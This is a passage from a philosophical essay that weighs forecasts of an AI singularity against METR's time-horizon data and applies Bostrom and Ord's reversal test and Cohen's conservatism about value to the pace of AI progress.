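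People who expect the future to resemble the past may mean that things will stay at their present level, or that they will keep growing at their present rate. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has grown by 7% a year for decades. Someone who expects no change might predict that it will still have 10,000 people in ten years, or that it will keep growing at the same rate and have almost 20,000.

Kurzweil assumes a constant rate of growth in his trend lines, so he too expects the future to resemble the past. An appeal to history can't settle his disagreement with Aaronson until we know which feature of the past is supposed to continue.

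METR's time horizon lets us compare the two assumptions. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then has an AI system attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the system's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system spends on them, which is usually much shorter.

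Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. The best horizon had been doubling about every 207 days. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, and METR (2026) measured its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. A forecast that assumed no further growth would have been 60 minutes, which is twelve times too low. A forecast that assumed the same growth rate would have been 60 × 2^(346/207), or about 190 minutes, which is almost four times too low.

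However, a single well-chosen year is weak evidence. A forecast of constant growth is much more accurate if we start with GPT-4 in March 2023 and stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Period | Horizon at the start | Forecast from constant level | Forecast from constant growth | Measured at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | 3.5 min | 3.5 min | 38 min | 60 min |
| February 2025 to February 2026 | 60 min | 60 min | 190 min | 719 min |

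METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, which includes the forecast of 38 minutes. The comparison slightly favors constant growth, because METR had used models from this period to estimate the 207-day trend. The constant-level forecast was badly wrong in both periods.

METR also revised its method between the two measurements. In January 2026 it enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated old scores (METR, 2026). The scores of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. (The 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the recalculated figure, and the original was 56.) The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the AI systems hadn't changed. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

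The twelve-hour figure is very uncertain too. The suite has few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, so METR's interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Without the tasks that METR has made public, the estimate drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. These figures are all well above 190 minutes, but the starting point is also uncertain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, constant growth would have brought it to about 5.6 hours, just inside the range for Opus 4.6. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

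Some doublings of an AI's time horizon are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that tasks which take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks which take them thirty. A system can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, but going from 30 minutes to five hours requires much more. This makes the growth before 2025 look less impressive and the growth since then look more impressive.

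### Forecasts that were too cautious

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-term risks for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025.

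The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. The experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) called even more surprising than the results on the tournament's other AI questions, which concerned scores on three benchmarks. According to the Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

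One miss on an event given a 2.3% chance would be excusable, since about one in 43 such events should happen. Four misses in the same direction look worse, but they were not independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. Anyone who failed to foresee those advances was likely to get all four wrong. The experts' advantage was also limited to particular subjects. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well over all 38 questions.

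The institute has since assembled a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, whom it surveys roughly every month. Although they have seen ChatGPT and its successors, they may be making the same mistake. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This judgement is interim, since the forecasts still have some time to run, and some panellists expected faster gains than the median.

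Even people who expect rapid progress have been too cautious about coding. In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any AI system would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance to a range of 15 to 40 hours. She deliberately went above the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. The following month, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt much too conservative and that she now expected more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. She had already taken the prospect of rapid progress seriously, giving a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research and development during 2026.

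Later in the year METR found stronger evidence that growth had sped up. It investigated research at Anthropic for eleven weeks and published its report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The finding covers one company, depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released, and comes from a heavily redacted report. But it suggests that the assumption of constant growth was too cautious for a broader measure than time horizons.

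The result surprised some AI researchers. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

### Forecasts that were too bold

Bold forecasts have failed too. The ultraintelligent machine that Good predicted had not been built by 2000. Vinge's forecast of 2005 to 2030 could still prove correct, though the early end of that range was far too early.

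Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to check because he attached dates to so many of them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he wrote that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to their computers, and that by 2019 keyboards would be rare. Neither happened, although speech recognition became very good. His forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 has fared much better. Many of his contemporaries thought that date absurdly early, but fewer people would say so now.

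In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Early in 2026 they checked their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario expects in two years would take a little over three. The scenario was too fast, but its error was much smaller than the twelvefold error from assuming that nothing would change. It was also too cautious in one respect. Mowshowitz reckons that the twofold acceleration METR found at Anthropic arrived several months ahead of the scenario's timetable.

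Forecasters on the website Metaculus have sometimes moved their dates later as time passed. Early in 2025 their median forecast for the first general AI system was about 2031. By July 2026 it was October 2032, so the expected wait had hardly shortened after about a year and a half of rapid progress on benchmarks. Over a longer period, the forecast has moved earlier. In 2020 the same community expected to wait several decades.

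Some of these errors follow a pattern. The cautious forecasters in the tournament underestimated AI's performance on examinations and benchmarks, where it only had to produce the right answers. Kurzweil's failed predictions about keyboards and dictation depended on what millions of people would choose to do once the technology existed. A forecaster can therefore be too cautious about what AI will be able to do and too bold about how soon it will change ordinary life. *AI 2027* doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it was also too bold about some measures of AI progress.

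### What a high score leaves out

Rising test scores alone do not establish the singularity thesis. On METR's measure, Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of twelve hours at a 50% success rate, but only a little over an hour at 80%. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, emphasizes this gap. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he says that success half the time on software tasks is no evidence of broad superintelligence. He is right, but the 80% horizons have been growing at a similar rate to the 50% horizons, so the gap gives little reason to expect progress to stop.

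The tasks are also unusually tidy, in that a program can check the answers and nobody has to negotiate with a colleague or work out what a client wanted. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. METR's expanded set of tasks from January had human completion times for only five of its 31 longest tasks, and estimates for the rest. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or endanger us. This goes too far, because systems that can do long programming tasks are useful for AI research even if they can't do most other jobs. But a twelvefold rise in the time horizon does not mean that AI has become twelve times as useful or intelligent.

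METR has been trying to test messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, updated its measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, AI systems had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgement, which a researcher needs to decide what is worth trying.

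The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap in data from inside AI companies. He compares the length of real tasks that AI can complete at OpenAI with the lengths forecast by *AI 2027* and by extrapolations of METR's chart. The real tasks are much shorter, and at an 80% success rate their length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Naam concludes that the charts badly overstate both present capabilities and how fast they will grow. His data come mostly from OpenAI and Google, while METR's finding of a twofold acceleration comes from Anthropic. The companies may differ, but research could also speed up considerably while AI still fails at long, messy assignments, because people can give it the many shorter pieces it does well.

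### How much failed prophecies prove

Forecasters who were surprised by an AI's mathematics medal should expect more surprises of that kind. But they needn't conclude that an intelligence explosion will soon begin, because years of rising benchmark scores don't necessarily show that AI self-improvement can sustain itself.

The failed prophecies are weak evidence too. Someone in 2000 might have given a 50% chance to a singularity during the coming century, with every year equally likely, and a 50% chance to none at all. After 25 years without one, she should lower the chance of a singularity by the end of the century to about 43%, but raise the chance for each remaining year from 0.5% to about 0.57%. The uneventful years therefore give her no reason to think a singularity is less likely next year.

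Every prediction of a singularity by 2025 was wrong for the same reason, that it hadn't happened by then. Once a forecaster has taken that fact into account, the number of people who made the prediction adds little to her estimate of whether a singularity will occur. But a long record of failed predictions is evidence about how reliable such predictions are. If people who confidently announce a date have usually been wrong, the next confident announcement should change her estimate less.

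Aaronson could accept all this and still say that the date is probably distant, but he would have to stop treating centuries and millennia as a firm estimate and allow a serious chance of a much earlier date. Ord's forecast is roughly similar in allowing for both early and late dates. He told Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. By transformative AI he meant AI capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the pace of scientific progress. He thought it could well take longer, but he couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months.

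## The charge of status quo bias and the reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006) make the most developed charge of status quo bias in *The Reversal Test*, though they were writing about people rather than machines. They imagine a safe and affordable genetic treatment that makes people more intelligent. Many would expect its long-term consequences to be bad on balance, and Bostrom and Ord suspect that status quo bias explains much of this opposition.

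We can't rigorously judge whether a more intelligent population would be a good thing, because we can't foresee its effects on society and politics, and might not know how to weigh them even if we could. So we fall back on intuition. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) explains, intuition tends to favour the existing state of affairs, so uncertainty makes people reluctant to change. If that is right, a singularity, which by definition nobody can foresee, should make people very reluctant to accept it.

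Bostrom and Ord call a preference for the status quo a bias only if it is irrational. Someone who turns down a new job because the old one pays better is not biased, and neither is someone with good reasons to fear superintelligence.

### Evidence for the bias

Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which one group of students received decorated mugs for filling in a questionnaire and another received large bars of Swiss chocolate. Anyone who wanted to swap could hold up a card marked "Trade", but about 90% kept what they had. Chance should have given about half the students the gift they liked less, whichever gift was more popular, so far more of them should have traded.

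Psychologists call this the endowment effect. It doesn't prove that the students made a mistake, because they may have grown fond of their mugs. Bostrom and Ord concede this and rely more on two studies in which fondness is a less likely explanation.

In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle. They could invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Other people read the same story, except that much of the money was already in one of these investments and switching would cost almost nothing. An investment was much more popular when the money was already in it. Emotional attachment probably doesn't explain this, because the investments were imaginary.

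Raymond Hartman and colleagues asked two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable kind. The groups were not random, and some customers may have arranged their lives around the service they had, so part of the difference in their choices could be reasonable. Bostrom and Ord admit that one can explain away any single study. They rely on the large body of research, in which further experiments have ruled out many of the other explanations, such as the effort of thinking about a switch.

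In 2021 Qinyu Xiao and colleagues repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's scenarios with American participants recruited online. They found strong evidence of status quo bias in three, including the investment portfolio, but little in the fourth, where people chose the colour of a car.

One likely cause of status quo bias is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose a change would bring gains worth 150 and losses worth 100. Someone who counts losses double will value the losses at 200 and reject the change. Since almost every change involves some losses, a loss-averse person will often reject changes that would be for the better.

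The wording of a choice also affects what people count as a loss. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, only 22% took the certain option. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with thousands of participants and found the same effect, though it was weaker. Wording affects experts too. In another study that Bostrom and Ord cite, physicians' preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer shifted markedly when researchers gave them death rates instead of survival rates.

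Another possible cause is omission bias, which leads people to prefer harm from inaction to lesser harm from action. In most studies the status quo is also what happens if nobody acts, so the two biases are easy to confuse. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron separated them in 1992 and found that people preferred inaction even when it would bring change. The distinction matters for AI because, at present, doing nothing leads to a great deal of change.

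### The reversal test

Critics of the intelligence treatment worry that more intelligent people might get bored more easily, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord suggest asking these critics whether it would be good to make people slightly less intelligent. Hardly anyone thinks so. The critics therefore seem to believe that human intelligence happens to be at just the right level, so that a small change in either direction would make things worse.

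The reversal test generalises this question:

1. Someone thinks that changing some quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would be good.
3. If she thinks that would be bad too, she should explain why no change to the quantity can improve our position.
4. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test relies on the idea of a local optimum. The present level of intelligence, or of any other quantity, is a local optimum if a small change in either direction would make things worse. If we plot how well things go against that quantity and get a smooth curve, a local optimum can occur only where the slope is zero, and most points on most curves have some slope. Where there is a slope, a small step in one direction is an improvement. A parachutist who lands at random in hilly country will probably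 not land on a summit, so if she claims that every direction leads downhill, we can reasonably ask how she knows.

The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the test to its own view. In a 2003 report it worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them. It then asked whether life expectancy had already risen too far, and said that it wouldn't want to reverse the increase but didn't consider the present average ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council dropped the subject there. If it thought both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it needed to explain why.

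Bostrom and Ord also apply the reversal test to inequality. If only the rich could afford cognitive enhancement, society might become less equal. But few people would welcome slight brain damage among the rich, although it would make society more equal. Bostrom and Ord also ask whether it would have been better for nobody to learn to read until everybody could. They do find one local optimum. If we consider only equality, a person of average welfare is already in the best position, because raising or lowering her welfare would increase inequality.

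### Four ways to meet the challenge

Bostrom and Ord discuss four replies that a critic could make, and think that all of them fail for intelligence.

The first argument comes from evolution. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to ideal, because natural selection would have weeded out people whose hearts were much too large or too small, and perhaps the same is true of intelligence. But humans evolved in a different environment. A sweet tooth helped people survive when calories were scarce, and now it makes them ill. A larger brain once needed food that people could hardly spare and made birth more dangerous, but today food is plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans. The right combination of mutations may also never have occurred. And selection favours traits that help people leave more descendants, whether or not those traits improve anyone's life.

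A critic could instead object to the transition costs. Many Americans who think the metric system is superior doubt that switching to it would be worth the trouble. This reply is attractive because the critic needn't claim that the present is ideal. Bostrom and Ord think the transition costs of increasing intelligence would be small. They argue that schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, and that society would bear most of the costs once but benefit permanently. They admit that nobody could add up every cost, so the comparison still depends partly on intuition, which may be biased.

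The argument from risk is also compatible with a better value existing somewhere. If a change has an equal chance of gaining 10 or losing 30, it loses 10 on average, so it is better to stay put. Bostrom and Ord accept the principle but point out that uncertainty can also favour change. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe might have listed the dangers, but it could not have imagined literature or medicine. More intelligent people might also be better at preventing pandemics and other disasters, in which case staying put carries its own risk.

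The last reply appeals to the person-affecting view, which implies that it may not matter whether future people could have better lives by being more intelligent. Bostrom and Ord answer that present people would benefit too, since a more capable younger generation could look after them in old age and find cures for their diseases. As for changing ourselves, nobody would eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent, so anyone who sees no benefit in being slightly more intelligent needs to explain why. A huge enhancement is harder to judge, because it might turn a person into somebody else. But children change enormously as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them.

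These answers work fairly well for a modest, safe increase in human intelligence. Bostrom and Ord simplified their case by assuming that the treatment is medically safe, but nobody can assume that superintelligence is safe.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to deal with transition costs and the other replies together. In their scenario, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Most of us would say people should take it.

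Many years later the poison is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than before the poisoning. Suppose average intelligence was 100, the poison lowered it to 95, and the therapy brought it back to 100. Without the poison it will rise to 105. Someone who thinks 100 is ideal should want the government to put more poison in the water, which is absurd. But if 105 is a good outcome here, it should also be good for a population that never drank the poison, which can reach it by taking the therapy.

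The general version likewise starts with a natural change that people would want to offset, and then supposes that the change goes away. If they would then rather keep their remedy than undo it, there is a strong case for adopting the remedy even where the natural change never occurs. Bostrom and Ord think this avoids the four replies, because anyone who decides against poisoning the water has already considered the risks and drawbacks of a more intelligent population.

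Bostrom and Ord don't think every change passes the reversal test. If everybody became four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, and there would be no obvious benefit. If people used growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height, they could sensibly stop taking it once the danger had passed.

### Applying the test to the pace of AI

Applying the reversal test to the pace of AI progress extends it beyond Bostrom and Ord's paper, which does not discuss that subject. If someone opposes speeding up progress, we can ask whether slowing it down would be good.

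Someone who opposes a change passes the reversal test if she says that a change in the opposite direction would be an improvement. Bostrom and Ord grant that this may be true of the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to what they did not choose. He also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children will be like, so he is not defending the present amount of parental control. Most people who call for caution about AI similarly want progress to be slower than it is now, so the charge of status quo bias is much less effective against them than those who make it suppose.

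The test is harder to pass for people who think AI should go neither faster nor slower. They have to explain why today's pace is best, although nobody chose it for its effects on human welfare. That pace depends on competition between companies, the supply of chips and investors' willingness to pay. An appeal to market selection would have the same weakness as the appeal to evolution, because competition favours companies that make money, and their pace of research may not be good for everyone else.

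Someone can pass the reversal test on the pace of AI and still face it on the level of AI capability. Suppose she wants AI to stay as capable as it is now. We can ask whether she would go back to the chatbots of 2022. If she wouldn't, she has to explain why the present level is better than both a higher and a lower one. She could answer that people have had time to discover how current systems fail, while nobody knows how much stronger ones would behave. This is a sensible version of the argument from risk. But she could have said the same in 2022, and would then have missed everything useful that came later. Her reasoning is a better argument for advancing as fast as testing allows than for staying at today's level permanently.

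Bostrom and Ord say in their footnote 23 that the test also tends to give a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. Suppose that the best pace of AI progress is 1.2 times today's and that any faster or slower pace is worse. The scores below are invented, and the best pace scores 100.

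| Pace, compared with today's | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well things go | 51 | 91 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 36 |

Halving and doubling the pace of AI research could both be bad even if today's pace is not ideal and going 10% faster would be an improvement. Disputes over AI are usually about very large changes, such as halting the most advanced research or letting it accelerate many times over, so rejecting both is not necessarily a sign of bias.

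### Which status quo?

Bostrom and Ord point out that "the status quo" can mean either the present value of some quantity or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. The two differ in the story of the poisoned water, because intelligence will rise unless somebody acts.

With AI, too, preserving the status quo is different from not intervening. METR found that progress at Anthropic had become nearly twice as fast, which suggests that today's pace may not last if people leave the companies alone. Keeping the present pace may therefore require new restrictions, and opposing any restriction may mean accepting a much faster pace. If rapid progress is the default, status quo bias could make people favour continuing it. Omission bias would push them in the same direction, because allowing companies to carry on feels less like a decision than stopping them does.

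Experiments suggest that people's answers can change with what they take to be the status quo. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its users a lifetime of pleasant simulated experiences, and most people say they would not plug in. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard told students that they had been living in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he gave them no information about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. Some of them may have had a good reason, since leaving meant losing everyone they knew. But a simple preference for reality can't explain both results.

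Researchers could run a similar experiment about AI. They could tell one group that capabilities will double every year unless governments intervene, and tell another that existing rules hold the doubling time to two years unless governments repeal them. If each group preferred the pace it had heard described as the default, that would be direct evidence of the bias. Individuals can test themselves with a related technique, mentioned in EA Forum's *Reversal test*, by imagining that a change has already happened and asking whether they would want to go back.

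The double reversal test can support either side in the dispute over the pace of progress. Suppose AI begins to do so much research that progress is about to double in speed. Governments respond by requiring outside safety checks before each large training run, which keeps the pace where it was. Later AI contributes less, and progress would fall to half its original speed if the checks stayed in place. Anyone who would keep the checks at that point has a reason to want them now.

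But we can also start with a chip shortage that threatens to halve the pace of progress. Governments subsidise research to make up for it, and when the shortage ends, keeping the subsidies would make progress twice as fast as before. Anyone who would keep them then has a reason to want them now. Someone who would keep both the checks and the subsidies has given contradictory answers about whether faster progress is good. She may just favour whatever policy is already in place. This casts some doubt on the water story too, since our reluctance to poison the water may come partly from a reluctance to act.

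### Nordmann, Weidemann and Clarke

In *If and Then*, the German philosopher Nordmann (2007) objects to the whole style of argument. He thinks writers on human enhancement begin with a remote possibility ("if this technology existed") and soon treat it as needing attention now. In his view, ethical concern is scarce and shouldn't be wasted on implausible futures. This was a fair complaint about genetic treatments for intelligence that nobody could provide. It has less force against a discussion of AI progress, because governments and companies already have to decide how fast to develop AI.

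Nordmann also accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between believing that human intelligence is already ideal and endorsing its enhancement. This is not quite fair, because they explicitly allow that a critic can refuse enhancement on grounds of transition costs or risk without thinking the present level is ideal. They do, however, reject both arguments in the case of intelligence.

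He is more persuasive when he says that they treat a human being as a collection of settings that one could optimise separately. Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, similarly criticises what he calls "economistic ethics". Bostrom and Ord had quoted Birch as an opponent who thought that if all parents chose more intelligent children, nobody would gain an advantage over anyone else. A defender of the test can reply that we often have to decide about one thing at a time, and that it is still useful to know whether a small change would help. But AI progress clearly illustrates the difficulty. Someone might want faster work on medicine and slower work on cyberattacks but be fairly content with the average pace, so asking her only about the average would miss what she wants to change.

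Nordmann's other main complaint is about the burden of proof. He says people who warned about global warming had to produce evidence for it, whereas Bostrom and Ord expect those who refuse to prepare for an unknown future to justify themselves. He compares this to creationists demanding that schools teach their doctrine because biologists can't prove evolution with absolute certainty. The philosopher Clarke gives the best reply in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016). He points out that creationists are trying to escape an overwhelming body of evidence, and that opponents of enhancement have no comparable evidence for their position. The test also requires less than Nordmann suggests. If a critic can't justify her position, Bostrom and Ord say only that we have reason to suspect a bias, which doesn't mean she has lost the argument.

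In 2009, Christian Weidemann concentrated on the double reversal test, which he thought could be useful but could also confuse matters, because the practical question in many debates about enhancement is how the transition costs compare with the benefits. By the time the poison disappears in Bostrom and Ord's story, people have already developed and taken the therapy, so their refusal to undo it does not show that another society should take on the costs of introducing it.

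Bostrom and Ord anticipated part of this. They considered whether people in the story might find higher intelligence less upsetting because they were already used to the therapy, and thought the difference far too small to matter. They could add that schools and laws would still have to adapt when intelligence rose to 105, so the story does include that adjustment. It leaves out the cost of the therapy itself, which is assumed to be small. For AI this omission would be serious, because a country that has already built its data centres may be wise to keep using them even if building them was a mistake.

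Clarke defends Bostrom and Ord against Nordmann, but he thinks that their account of the test needs changes, that opponents of enhancement can meet its burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than its inventors believed. He is also unconvinced by the story of *Australopithecus*. A more intelligent tribe would probably have lived longer, which Clarke counts in favour of the change. But the available evidence suggests that people in pre-industrial cultures are at least as happy as people in modern societies, and he sees no good reason to think that the tribe would have become happier.

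The best reply is that happiness is not all that matters. Bostrom and Ord gave the examples of literature, art and humour, which many people would value even if they did not make life happier on the whole. The reversal test also doesn't depend on the story. But Clarke's doubt weakens the claim that unforeseen consequences tend to favour greater intelligence, and it applies equally to the claim that a superintelligent civilisation would obviously be better than ours.

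### A bias towards novelty

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their opponents could accuse them of the opposite mistake, a bias in favour of the new. They offer the reversal test as a way of judging between the two sides, but it can detect only status quo bias, because it picks out only people who think both faster and slower AI would be worse than the current pace. An enthusiast who wants faster AI because it is new and exciting will pass, and so will someone who wants slower AI because they loathe computers, so passing is no evidence of good judgement.

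We could look for a bias towards novelty by imagining that the new arrangement was old. Suppose machines had run the economy and made the important decisions for centuries, and somebody proposed handing these jobs to people. An AI enthusiast who found this proposal thrilling should wonder how much of her enthusiasm for AI depends on novelty. She might still have good reasons to prefer machines, such as the lives their medicine had saved, and those reasons would apply whichever arrangement was new.

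Both biases could be at work in the same person. Clarke notes that people have many cognitive biases, which conflict and can combine in unexpected ways, so he considers it speculative to predict which way someone will err overall. An AI researcher might underrate the dangers of a project she finds exciting and also be too attached to the way her company works.

Bostrom and Ord also assume that fondness for the present cannot excuse a mistaken ethical judgement. They allow that a student may reasonably keep a mug because she has grown fond of it, but they think an ethical judgement is about which outcome is better, not which one a person likes. Conservatives about value reject this assumption and hold that a preference for what exists need not be a mistake.

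## Conservatism about value: keeping what is already good

The best-known defence of such a preference comes from G. A. Cohen, a Marxist who taught political philosophy at All Souls College, Oxford, and firmly opposed the Conservative Party. Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's late writings reports that a proposal for All Souls to accept outside money prompted Cohen to set out his case. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable.

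### Valuing a thing and valuing its value

Cohen thinks it is a mistake to treat everything valuable like a banknote. Most people would swap a ten-pound note for a twenty, because a banknote matters only for the amount it is worth. If only the amount of value counted for paintings and colleges too, we should destroy any good one as soon as we could replace it with a slightly better one.

He distinguishes two ways of valuing something for more than the amount of value in it. A thing has particular value if we should cherish it as the valuable thing it is, whoever it belongs to. It has personal value if it matters to someone because of her connection with it. For example, an old wedding dress matters to a woman because she wore it, and a finer dress would not replace it.

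*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates particular value with an invented story about Michelangelo. He has carved his David from a unique material, then realises he could reuse it for a statue of Eve that everyone agrees would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view, he should not destroy David to make Eve. In a second version there is enough material for both statues, but as soon as Michelangelo finishes Eve he thinks of an even better statue, which he could make only by destroying her. Replacing Eve seems much more acceptable than replacing David. Pugh and colleagues conclude that we want to keep David largely because of its long history, which is a matter of personal value. If they are right, there is much less reason to protect newly created things.

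Cohen also thinks we should accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything. He imagines a man who keeps replacing defective parts of his body and brain with perfect artificial ones, and calls this "a ghastly scenario". Kurzweil looks forward to a similar future, in which people merge with their machines.

A large enough improvement can justify replacing something good, though Cohen thinks we should still regret what we lose. Justice always comes first, so nobody can defend an unjust institution merely by pointing out that it already exists.

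### Burke and Oakeshott on what we can know

An older conservative argument against sweeping change is that we know too little to attempt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers describe conservatism as scepticism about abstract reasoning in politics and an appeal to living tradition. Edmund Burke, who attacked the French Revolution in 1790, thought that one person's reason was very limited compared with the experience accumulated in institutions over many generations. People who destroy an institution may learn what it did only afterwards.

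In his 1956 essay *On Being Conservative*, Michael Oakeshott adds that the loss from a change is certain and the gain only possible, so the burden of proof lies with those who want the change. He preferred small, slow changes, with time to see the effects of each. O'Hara, writing about the same tradition in *Conservatism, Epistemology, Risk and Mind*, defines conservatism as an ideology that tries to make change safe, not necessarily to stop it.

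The story of Michelangelo shows how these arguments differ from Cohen's. Everyone in it knows for certain that Eve would be better, so doubts about our knowledge give no reason to keep David, but Cohen would keep it anyway. With AI, careful trials might in principle satisfy Burke that a new arrangement worked, but they would not satisfy someone who objected to losing the old one. Oakeshott partly agrees with Cohen, because he also writes warmly about enjoying familiar things for what they are.

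### When it is rational to prefer the status quo

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) applies Cohen's principle to the charge of bias. He defines status quo bias as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, and argues that this tendency is sometimes fully rational. Bostrom and Ord use the term only for irrational preferences, so they would have to exclude the rational cases.

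Nebel doesn't claim that something's mere existence is a reason to keep it. He imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, without accidents or cost. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because Britons drive there now. In the biblical story of Job, by contrast, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as before. Job would not be mistaken to still wish that his first children had lived.

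Conservatism about value gives some people an answer to the reversal test. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower human intelligence can say that both changes would damage existing ways of life worth keeping, without claiming that the present level is the best one. Nebel calls this only a "partial rescue", because the reasons for raising intelligence may still be stronger. He also warns that people may give the principle too much weight or use it as a rationalisation.

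The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen's principle is status quo bias turned into a theory. If people have an irrational desire to keep things as they are, we should distrust the intuitions that make the principle attractive. Nebel could attribute some of that desire to a proper attachment to good things, but this hardly explains why people favoured the existing investment in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's imaginary inheritance. A similar bias may well affect our intuitions about David.

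One way to avoid the problem is to do without a general preference for existing things. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) argues that certain properties of some valuable things directly warrant conserving them. Defenders of that view would have to identify these properties, but they wouldn't need to defend status quo bias.

Nebel's argument also offers only limited support to defenders of the present pace of AI research, because hardly anyone cherishes a rate of progress for its own sake. Someone who opposes both faster and slower research would have to name valuable things that each change would destroy.

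### Changing something without replacing it

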